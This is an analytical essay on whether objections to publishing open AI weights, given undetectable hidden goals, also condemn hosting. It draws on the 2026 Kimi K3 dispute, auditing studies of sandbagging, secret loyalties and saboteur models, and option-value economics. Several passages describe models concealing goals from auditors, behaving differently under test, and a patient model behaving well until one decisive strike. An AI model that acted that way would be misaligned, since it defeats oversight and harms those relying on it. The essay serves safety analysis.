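# Does the Case Against Releasing Unverifiable AI Models Also Condemn Hosting Them?

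## The objection to open release and the reply that it proves too much

A modern AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and together with a fairly short program they determine what the model writes or does in response to a request. A company that has trained a model can offer it to the public in two ways.

In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter the model. In a hosted deployment, the weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and people use the model remotely through an app such as ChatGPT, an API (a channel by which other companies' software sends requests to the model) or an agent product, which lets the model carry out tasks with tools like a web browser. Writers often call hosted models "closed" or "proprietary".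 Many also call open-weight models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

The same model can be both hosted and openly released. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a hosted service. Outsiders could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), because Moonshot was holding the weights back until 27 July. That day it released them as a 1.56-terabyte download on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through a single marketplace.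 Most people who use K3 will presumably still do so on somebody else's server, since few own machines that can hold it, but no one company now runs all the servers. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with it, but Moonshot would have to enforce that in court because it cannot shut down copies that other companies run.

### Misuse, misalignment and hidden goals

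In misuse, a model does harm because a person wants it to. For example, a criminal asks it for a way into a bank's computers, and the model provides one.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Suppose the bank's engineer asks a model to repair the bank's software, and the model does so but also leaves a security hole nobody requested. A filter that looks for criminals and their requests would find nothing to block, because the engineer is honest and the request is innocent. Unintended aims are possible because developers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's behaviour scores well on the training tasks, rather than writing aims into the weights directly, and more than one set of aims can produce the same good scores.

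A hidden goal is one that a model pursues in some circumstances but that testing has not revealed. The engineer might check the model's repairs for a month and find them all sound, because the model leaves security holes only in payment software or only when it finds no sign of a reviewer. Misuse is easier to test for, at least in principle, because testers can check whether the model is able to give dangerous help at all. A model that knows nothing useful about pathogens cannot help anyone make one. To rule out a hidden goal, testers would have to show that the model does not pursue one in any situation, but their tests cover only the situations they thought to create.

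Retraining can blur the line between the two kinds of harm. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to break into computers has produced a model with aims that its original developer never intended. This is still misuse, because a person chose those aims.

### The objection and the reply

According to the unverifiability objection, developers should not publish the weights of capable models until somebody can rule out hidden goals. No method now available can do this, and nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights, so a hidden goal discovered later would stay in circulation with the model.

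Critics of this objection reply that it proves too much. A company can host the same model, with the same possible hidden goal, in an app that serves millions of people. If failure to rule out hidden goals is enough to forbid publishing the weights, it is also enough to forbid hosting the model. Most people who make the objection accept hosted models, so they cannot really believe that this failure is enough to forbid either.

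"Proving too much" is an old complaint in logic. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of a believer who tells an atheist that atheism is untenable because nobody can disprove the existence of God. The atheist answers that nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either. The believer's argument needs an unstated premise, roughly that people should not disbelieve what they cannot disprove, which would also rule out disbelief in Bigfoot. The believer does disbelieve in Bigfoot and so has to give up the premise. The atheist's reply removes one reason to believe in God but does not show that God doesn't exist.

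Moti Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* distinguishes three things that a critic may mean by the charge. The critic may grant that the conclusion follows and infer that a premise is false, or grant the premises and infer that the conclusion does not follow. More mildly, the critic may mean that the argument gives a reason for its conclusion, but a weaker one than its defender supposed, because a parallel argument gives an equally good reason for something implausible. For AI models, the mild charge seems the fairest. Few objectors claim to have a deductive proof, and a critic can admit that an unverified model is worrying while denying that the worry alone settles how a company may offer it. Uncertainty about hidden goals would still count against publishing weights, but the objector would need some further reason to conclude that they should not be published.

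The charge of proving too much depends on two conditions, both of which readers raised in the comments under the Slate Star Codex post. First, the parallel must hold, because the charge relies on an analogy and the defender can reply that the cases differ. Second, the defender must reject the unwelcome conclusion. An argument that would also condemn private property proves too much for a liberal but not for a Marxist. Likewise, the reply about hosting does not work against somebody who would shut down hosted models too.

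Most objectors accept hosting, so they need a difference between the two cases. The obvious one is already in the second sentence of their argument: a host, unlike a publisher, can withdraw a model. Some versions of the objection may not be able to use that difference. Another commenter described a problem of appearances. The honest reply to a charge of proving too much is often a fine distinction, but one introduced late looks like an excuse to an audience, especially when the person drawing it sells hosted models.

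### The quarrel of July 2026

That suspicion ran through the summer's public dispute, which Kimi K3 set off. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, put it fourth in the world. The Trump administration had been weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of "distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs.

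American technology companies answered with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The version that Nvidia first posted had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not sign.

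Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own systems. On safety, the signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because these "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The point about undetectable failures is the closest the letter comes to the proves-too-much reply, since a hidden goal in a hosted model would be such a failure. The signatories ask policymakers not to assume that closed systems are safer by default, which is a milder conclusion than the reply's.

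Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, in a post on the company's position (Anthropic). His main worry was that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than America's, and he wrote that whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that worry. His second was that people may use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models "may have serious alignment problems". He thought open models potentially carry a higher risk here, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

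He argued that barring American businesses from using open models would do nothing about this risk, because the people who mean harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead of a ban, he asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He thought the tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

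This is a reasonable programme for misuse, where a test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It fits the unverifiability objection less well, because someone who holds that no test can rule out a hidden goal will not expect testing to settle the question. Amodei also left open whether open and closed models would have to meet the same standard, which is most of what is in dispute about hidden goals.

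Both camps had money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model. Nvidia sells the chips on which many open models run. These interests help explain why each side was so ready to treat the other's arguments as a pretext, but they have no bearing on whether the arguments are sound.

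### The narrower question

Most of this dispute was about misuse. Amodei's example against the letter was a pandemic virus, which an attacker with a capable enough model might weaponise quickly, while the defence takes years. The focus on misuse continued into the autumn. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a late-September report in which Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

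Writers who separate human misuse from loss of control tend to say little about the models' own aims. Scott Alexander draws the distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* and remarks that nobody, including the big companies, currently knows how to align AI. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, deliberately leave out loss of control. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does, and they undertake to add it if such evidence appears. This is close to the factual claim that a defender of the proves-too-much reply would want. But Z.AI publishes open models and has an interest in the answer, and an absence of evidence is weak support when the danger is hard to detect. The framework also describes open-weight release as "one-directional", because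 a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never close an open one. The objection to open release relies on the same premise about irreversibility, though Tse and colleagues apply it mainly to misuse and accidents.

Apart from misuse, there is the narrower case of a model whose users are honest but which may have a hidden goal that no test can rule out. The assurance bar for a way of deploying a model is the amount and kind of safety evidence a company must have before deploying it that way. Does a host's continuing power over the model justify a lower bar for hosting it than for publishing it?

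Those who answer yes point to four advantages.

The first is recall, which means withdrawing a model from use after deployment. A host can do this for everyone who uses the model through its service by no longer answering requests. A developer who has published the weights can delete the download page, but people who already have copies can keep running them.

Patching means fixing a known fault by changing either the model or the filters around it. If a host learned that its model was leaving security holes in payment software, it could retrain the model or check all the payment code the model writes. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports Amodei's argument that developers can no longer update guardrails or revoke access once the weights are out.

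Defenders of hosting also cite control over updates, since a patch helps only the people who run the patched version. The host decides which version of the model answers each request, so when it replaces a faulty version, all its users move to the new one, whether or not they have heard of the fault. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected model too, but Tse and colleagues observe that the correction works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

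The last advantage is usage visibility, the provider's ability to see what people ask a model and what the model does. Anthropic, for instance, automatically screens queries to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close the accounts that send them. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines sees none of that traffic and may learn of a harmful act only when somebody reports it.

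## Which versions of the objection also condemn hosting

Written out in steps, the unverifiability objection looks like this:

1. Nobody can now rule out that a capable model has a hidden goal.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them.
3. So developers should not publish the weights of capable models.

The premises are about what people can do, but the conclusion is about what developers ought to do. The conclusion follows only if the argument adds a rule for when this kind of doubt should stop a developer. Objectors rarely state that rule. Several rules would support the conclusion, and whether the objection also condemns hosting depends on which one they use.

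The premise about hidden goals needs examining first, because both sides rely on it.

### How much doubt there is

"Cannot rule out" may mean only that nobody has proved that a model has no hidden goals. That is true of every large model, and banks hire clerks without such proof. The phrase may also mean that nobody has shown hidden goals to be unlikely, which is a much more serious claim. Or it may mean that there is no evidence either way, so an auditor knows no more after a month of tests than before.

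Researchers can measure how good audits are by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its own reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

Auditors have done worse in later games. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe one that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. A "red team" of three or four people trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A "blue team" of the same size had 160 person-hours to tell them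 apart, and could read transcripts, prompt the models freely and examine their internal activations. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two of the five right, still worse than chance.

A sandbagging model hides an ability rather than a goal, but auditors face much the same problem, because the behaviour appears only under conditions they don't know. The red team was trying to fool the auditors, so a goal that arose by accident in training might be easier to find. One game with one blue team also cannot give a reliable detection rate.

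Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. One behaviour was to give only praise to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. An automated investigator, built on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. On the group of models that was hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22.2%. Tools that read a model's internal activations did worse than the best prompting tools. A stronger investigator would presumably do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

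In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty to one politician in small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged violence or sabotage that would help the politician, but only when a user already held extreme views of that kind, and then in about 70% of conversations. Auditors who used a fixed set of prompts and didn't know the politician's name never found the loyalty, even when they knew what triggered it. Once they knew the name, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts.

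In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who reviewed its output identified all five models within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. The team hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The result is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would notice an overt saboteur, but little evidence about whether it would notice a careful one.

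The claim that there is no evidence either way is therefore false. If an audit sometimes finds hidden behaviours, a clean result is some evidence that there are none. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten models of some kind has a hidden goal, that an audit would detect it 58% of the time, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden goal falls from 10% to about 4.5%, because 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045. If the audit detects only 22.2% of hidden goals, the chance falls to about 8%. Both results depend mostly on the starting figure of 10%, which the audits can't supply.

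The sum leaves out false alarms, which are common. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated auditor that examined models without being told what, if anything, was wrong with them. When a model was instructed not to deny having goals, the auditor rarely cleared it, even if it had no planted quirk.

A clean audit is even weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the models were asked directly, the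 scores don't measure how often they notice a test unprompted or act on it.

The evidence conflicts on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being under test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being under test. Both findings could be true, but of different models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being under test so often that the evaluations were unreliable.

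The premise is fair if it means that nobody has shown hidden goals to be very unlikely in a model that conceals them, but this doesn't make such goals probable.

### Three rules that would complete the argument

Each of these rules, added to the premises, yields the conclusion that developers should not publish, though the last also needs some estimates.

- Version A: nobody should deploy a model in any way until somebody has ruled out hidden goals in it.
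- Version B: while nobody can resolve that doubt, nobody should take an irreversible step with the model.
- Version C: a developer should deploy a model in a given way only if the expected harm of doing so is smaller than the expected benefit.

The reply refutes version A for anyone who accepts hosting, because version A applies to every way of deploying a model, including hosting. The premise about withdrawal does not help, because version A does not depend on it and would rule out publication even if developers could recall published weights at will.

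Version B does use that premise. On this version, nobody should publish because publication is irreversible and the doubt remains. The same reasoning applies to hosting only if hosting is irreversible too, which seems false because a host can stop answering requests. But a host may be unable to do this in practice if thousands of businesses depend on the model, and in that case version B condemns hosting as well.

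Hosting can also lead to irreversible harm. Suppose a hosted model with a hidden goal leaves security holes in the payment software of a thousand firms on its first afternoon, and thieves empty the accounts that night. The provider can withdraw the model in the morning, but the money is gone. If version B forbids any step that might lead to irreversible harm, it forbids hosting as well, and the reply refutes it just as it refutes version A. Defenders of version B must therefore mean the narrower rule that nobody should start something that nobody can then stop. That rule is sensible if most of the harm from a hidden goal would come after somebody had noticed, but being able to stop the model helps much less if most of the harm would come in the first afternoon.

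Another difficulty for version B is that the doubt about hidden goals also covers weak models. The smallest model that Lamerton and Roger trained had 1.5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop, and the auditors missed its secret loyalty too. Read literally, version B forbids publishing a model of that size, and hardly anybody wants to forbid that. Objectors avoid the problem by limiting their claim to capable models. But capability matters because of the harm a capable model could do, and once the size of the harm counts, it's hard to see why its probability and the benefits of release shouldn't count too. Version B then starts to turn into version C. Defenders of version B can answer that they want a rule for cases where the possible harm is enormous and any estimate of its probability would be a guess. That is a reasonable place for a rule, but they still have to say which models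 it covers.

Developers sometimes act on something like version B. Tse and colleagues suggest that when a model's risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards, its developer might offer it through an API while evaluating whether to publish the weights. They cite GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested that model first, then Z.AI widened access and added an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This approach works well when evaluations can settle whether to publish, as they often can for misuse. But nobody knows how to complete an evaluation for hidden goals, so a developer who followed version B strictly might keep hosting the model indefinitely.

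Version C makes the dispute one about quantities. The reply is right that the chance *p* that a model has a hidden goal is the same whether the company hosts the model or publishes it. But the expected harm is *p* multiplied by the harm that the goal would do, and that harm may be smaller under hosting, because a host that discovers the fault can limit further damage. The critic has to show that this difference is small, and the objector has to show that it is large enough for the expected harm to outweigh the benefits of publishing but not those of hosting. The reply no longer refutes the objection by itself and becomes the mild charge that Mizrahi describes. Version C could also condemn both ways of deploying a model or neither, and it might favour publication if hosting has dangers of its own.

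### Those who would stop both

The reply works only against people who accept hosting, and some people don't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI. MIRI's *The Problem* says that developers have no methods for giving a system particular inner properties or for verifying that it has them, which is a general form of the premise about hidden goals. It adds that an AI more capable than humans and pursuing some goal would treat correction and shutdown as obstacles. Unless governments intervene to halt development, it says, "human extinction is the default outcome", and MIRI's research leaders put the probability above 90%. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), published in June, shows that the group is still campaigning for a global halt.

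Somebody who believes this needs only version B, not version A, and the claim that nobody could count on switching such a model off. Hosting the model would then be irreversible, and training it might be too, since a new model runs on its developer's computers before any customer sees it. When a critic tells MIRI that its argument against open weights also condemns hosting, MIRI can agree and say that training should stop as well. The critic then has to dispute the premises, for example by denying that a model would resist withdrawal or that training methods are as blind as MIRI says.

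Even advocates of a halt don't apply the rule to every model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty under which governments would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The treaty would cover new models of quite modest size by current standards, since by the paper's figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. But people could keep using existing AI, which the paper describes as safe. Nobody has ruled out hidden goals in existing models either, so Scher and colleagues must be relying on those models' limited abilities rather than on any verification, and their position therefore isn't version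 A.

A more drastic proposal comes closer to condemning hosting. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that one of the leading developers, no matter which, should close and announce that it does not know how to make the technology safe. That company would presumably stop hosting its models. But the immediate aim is to influence other developers and governments by example, and the proposal would make sense even to somebody who thought today's models harmless.

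Neither proposal has much to do with whether a company publishes its weights. Astral Codex Ten observes that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and that the few whose proposals would in practice rule out open-weight models treat this as an unfortunate side effect.

### Those who would stop neither

The opposite response is that present models may well have hidden goals but can't do enough harm with them to justify forbidding either release or hosting. A model that can't carry out a long plan unaided will make little progress toward a hidden goal that requires one.

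In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reached roughly this conclusion about the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Their reasoning resembles version C, because they claim that the danger is small enough to accept without claiming that anyone has ruled out hidden goals.

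The report deserves some weight, since the evaluation organisation METR reviewed it independently and Anthropic published the review. But it is a company's assessment of its own products, and it relies partly on audits that Treutlein and colleagues later tested and found able to catch saboteurs that weren't hiding. It also covers models more than a year old, while the case for stopping neither release nor hosting depends entirely on present capability, so each generation needs a new assessment. Finally, Bowman and colleagues assessed models under Anthropic's control. Reaching the same conclusion about published weights would require assessing the model as it runs on other people's machines, where the developer can't monitor it.

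Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to think that open weights add little to the risk of an AI takeover. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so if the closed ones are aligned, there will be about six months to issue warnings and prepare. But if the closed models also have hidden goals, the lead is not reassuring, because the more capable models are the hosted ones.

Anyone who judges present models harmless enough to publish must also allow for changing their mind. Published weights don't become more capable by themselves, so a model that was harmless in 2026 may stay nearly harmless. But people can retrain it or connect it to better tools, and if it is later judged dangerous, no one can recall the copies.

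### Two thought experiments

Real cases combine several differences. For example, when a company publishes weights, it loses control of the file and the power to end its use at the same time. Two imaginary cases separate these two losses.

Suppose that a developer could publish weights that erase themselves, wherever they are, a year after release. Until then, anybody can download, run and alter them. Version A forbids this, because the doubt about hidden goals hasn't changed. Version B is less clear. If "irreversible" means that nobody can ever end what the developer began, the self-erasing model is permissible, because it will be gone in a year. But if somebody discovers a hidden goal in the second month, the model will go on pursuing it for another ten months, and the developer won't be able to stop it.

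Most people drawn to version B would presumably object to this, because they want the power to stop a model when they learn that something is wrong with it, and an expiry date doesn't give them that. But they would probably object less than they would to permanent weights, which suggests that they also care about the length of exposure. Version C handles the case easily, because ten months of harm is less than unending harm.

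Deleting the file might not remove the hidden goal either, because the goal could persist in "student" models that people had distilled from the original during the year. In the *Distillation for Incrimination* experiments, the auditor could recognise planted quirks in such students, and it needed fewer answers to do so than with the original models. Customers of a hosted model can also train students on its answers, so withdrawing it might leave copies of the fault behind too.

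Suppose a company hosts a model and has bound itself never to withdraw or change it, perhaps by signing a contract that would bankrupt it if the service stopped. The weights never leave its computers, and it can read every request and answer. Versions A and B both forbid this. Version B applies even though the company has published nothing, because the promise was an irreversible step. If a hidden goal comes to light, the model will keep acting on it for as long as customers use the service, much as a published model would.

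Under Version C, this company differs somewhat from one that publishes weights. The bound host can see what its model is doing and tell affected customers exactly what happened to them, and outsiders can't retrain the model. But the host's main remedy is to warn people, which a publisher can do too, and an honest user who hears the warning can delete a downloaded model as easily as close an account. Neither company can protect people who miss or ignore the warning.

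Version B therefore depends on whether somebody is able and willing to stop the model when a fault appears, not on where the weights are kept. A host whose customers, contracts or revenue would always prevent it from stopping the model is in the same position as the company that made the promise, so version B condemns its service along with the published weights.

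## What the power to stop a model is worth

If a host is free and willing to withdraw its model, anyone who applies version C, which weighs expected harm against expected benefit, needs to know how much harm the power to withdraw it would prevent. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, asking how much more careful people should be about a step they cannot undo.

### The value of keeping a choice open

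Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it, without yet knowing what the forest is worth. If the officials preserve it this year, they can still allow logging next year, but if they let loggers clear it, they cannot undo the clearing. Waiting can therefore be right even if logging looks slightly better on today's estimates, because the officials may learn something that changes their minds. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more.

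Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the same problem through plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who treat an uncertain future value as certain to equal its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. One consequence is that people who expect more information before their later choices should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this prediction in the laboratory, and their subjects' choices strongly supported it.

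The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. Preserving a forest throughout yields 320 if the forest proves very valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. Waiting and then developing the land yields 140 in either case. Suppose for simplicity that the two cases are equally likely. Officials who commit now to preserving the forest forever can expect (320 + 60) / 2 = 190. Officials who wait to learn the forest's value before choosing can expect (320 + 140) / 2 = 230.

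The extra 40 comes entirely from what the officials learn. If they never found out which kind of forest they had, they would do best to keep preserving it, and waiting would be worth 190, the same as the commitment. The OECD also concludes that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The officials must also find out before the forest is gone.

In environmental law, Sunstein (2006) recommended in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should "purchase an 'option'" to prevent it later, which means accepting some cost now to be able to act then. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) called this cost an "irreversibility premium" and warned against accepting it automatically. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but that doesn't justify special precautions to protect wisdom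 teeth. Acting and waiting may also both cause irreversible losses. A government that waits to learn more about climate change lets greenhouse gases build up for centuries, while one that acts at once makes firms spend money they can't recover.

### Hosting as a way of waiting

For an AI developer, publishing the weights is like clearing the forest. Hosting the model is closer to a firm trying out a new technology in one department than to leaving the forest alone, because a hosted model is already at work for customers, and a hidden goal can do harm while the developer is learning about it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how businesses adopt AI, contrasts such a pilot with waiting, which keeps the firm flexible but builds no capability inside it. A pilot teaches the firm something while leaving the larger decision open. A developer that hosts a model similarly learns from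 its use, which it couldn't do if it withheld the model.

The paper also repeats a warning from earlier work by Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions amounts to a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit to the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make. A host has a credible right if it would withdraw a faulty model, which is assumed here. Its loss is limited only if the model can't do most of its damage before the withdrawal, and the host has a meaningful decision to make only if it will have learned something new by then.

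The value of being able to stop a model therefore depends on whether the host learns faster than the harm accumulates. Climate economics has a similar problem. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) notes that waiting can be the best policy if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of fast tipping favour early action. For a model with a hidden goal, early action would mean not deploying it.

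### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how much the race matters. Its inputs are illustrative, and nobody should read them as estimates for any real model.

Let *p* be the chance that a model has a hidden goal that was not found in testing, and let *H* be the harm that goal would do if the model ran without intervention for its whole useful life, assumed to be 36 months. Suppose at first that the harm accrues at a constant rate. If the developer publishes the weights and every copy runs for the full 36 months, the expected harm is *p* × *H*.

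Now suppose the developer hosts the model instead, and the flaw is discovered and the model recalled at a constant combined rate of 0.25 a month. A flawed model then runs for about 4 months on average (1 / 0.25), against 36 for published weights, so the expected harm is one-ninth as large. About one flawed model in twenty would still be running after a year.

This overstates the disadvantage of publication, because honest people who hear about the fault may stop using their copies. If half the published copies stop at discovery and the rest keep running, the average copy runs for (4 + 36) / 2 = 20 months, and the gap falls from ninefold to fivefold. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, makes the general point that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends partly on how far the effects would fade if people stopped adding to them.

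Publishing the weights might also reveal a hidden goal sooner, since outside researchers could examine them. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the usual case for caution can fail when only the irreversible step brings new information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. Suppose outsiders would find the hidden goal in one month on average, while the host would take four. For published copies to run no longer on average than the hosted model, about 91% of them would have to stop at discovery.

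From here on, the comparison goes back to the assumption that no published copy stops, which favours hosting.

The assumption of steady harm also favours hosting. A hidden goal might do part of its damage in one strike, before anyone notices that something is wrong. Let *s* be the share of *H* that comes in this way. The host can't prevent that share. It can cut the rest to a ninth, so the harm from hosting, as a fraction of the harm from publishing, is

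*s* + (1 − *s*) / 9.

If a tenth of the harm comes in the strike, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the gap between publishing and hosting is fivefold. If half of it does, the fraction is about 0.56 and the gap is only 1.8-fold.

The table also gives the gap for other speeds of discovery. Each figure is the expected harm from publishing the model divided by the expected harm from hosting it.

| Average time to discovery and recall | All harm steady | 10% of harm in one strike | 50% of harm in one strike |
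|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 36 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 4 months | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 36 months | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A host that needs one month rather than twelve to act is about eleven times better at limiting harm if all the harm is steady, but barely better if half of it comes in one strike. Even if the host responds instantly after the strike, the improvement can't exceed a factor of 1 / *s*, where *s* is the share of harm that comes at once. That limit is 10 if the share is a tenth and 2 if it is half. A provider might take hours to notice a fault, or might never notice it.

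To turn the gap into a decision, suppose that deploying the model brings a benefit worth 1% of *H*, whether the developer hosts it or publishes it. Publishing is then worthwhile only if *p* is below 1%. Hosting is worthwhile if *p* is below 9% when the harm is steady, 5% when a tenth of it comes in one strike and 1.8% when half of it does. (Strictly, a host that withdraws a model also loses the rest of its benefits, which would lower the 9% to about 8.3%.)

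In the earlier illustration, a clean audit left a 4.5% chance that the model had a hidden goal. With the present figures, a developer shouldn't publish a model with that result. It could host the model if no more than a tenth of the harm would come at once, but it shouldn't if half would.

The harm the host avoids equals *p* × *H* × (1 − *s*) × 8/9. If *p* is 2% and all the harm is steady (*s* = 0), the power to stop the model is worth about 1.8 times the model's whole benefit. That falls to about 0.9 times if half the harm comes in one strike, and to nothing if all of it does (*s* = 1).

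### A flaw that shows itself only once

An *s* close to 1 is plausible. A model that pursued its hidden goal clumsily would give its developer a reason to withdraw it, so a model that could understand this would do better to behave well until it could succeed. Instead of leaving security holes in payment software every week, it would leave none until it was working at enough banks, and then empty all the accounts in one night. The host would see nothing but good work until that night, and recalling the model afterwards would save little.

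Testing makes this problem worse, because *p* covers only the goals that testing missed. Suppose ten models in a batch have hidden goals. Five would act on them steadily and five would wait. The auditors catch four of the steady models but only one of the patient ones, which show less evidence of their goals. Five flawed models pass, and four of them are patient. If the patient ones would do all their harm in one strike, the average *s* among the five is 0.8 and the gap between publishing and hosting is about 1.2. Better tests for steady models would make the patient share of those that pass even larger.

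The possibility that a model is concealing its goals is the best reason to distrust a clean audit, but a host's power to withdraw a model helps least against one that does this. So the more the unverifiability objection relies on concealment, the stronger the reply that it proves too much, because it would also condemn hosting.

Defenders of hosting can answer that the goal may be discovered before the model can achieve it. A host runs many copies of the same weights, and they all have to wait for the right moment across a very large number of conversations. One copy may act too early, or mention its goal where somebody can read it, as one of Anthropic's planted saboteurs did. A more careful model might be less likely to make such a mistake, but a single one could expose all the copies.

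Detection methods may also improve. Ten months after deployment, researchers might invent a tool that finds a goal every earlier audit missed. The host could run it on the model, confirm the result and withdraw the model before it did anything wrong. This is option value as Arrow and Fisher described it, because the news arrives before the loss. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds when information is worth more to somebody in a more flexible position. News of a dormant goal is worth more to a host, which can stop every copy it runs, than to a publisher, which can only warn people. After a completed strike, news of the goal is worth little to either of them.

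The value of being able to stop a patient model therefore depends on whether discovery comes before the strike. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes a similar race in a model of misuse. It finds that early access to a powerful model gives trusted defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying protection before their adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose a patient model's opportunity to strike comes at a constant rate, after 12 months on average, and the strike does all the harm. A published model that nobody stops then has a 95% chance of striking within its 36 months.

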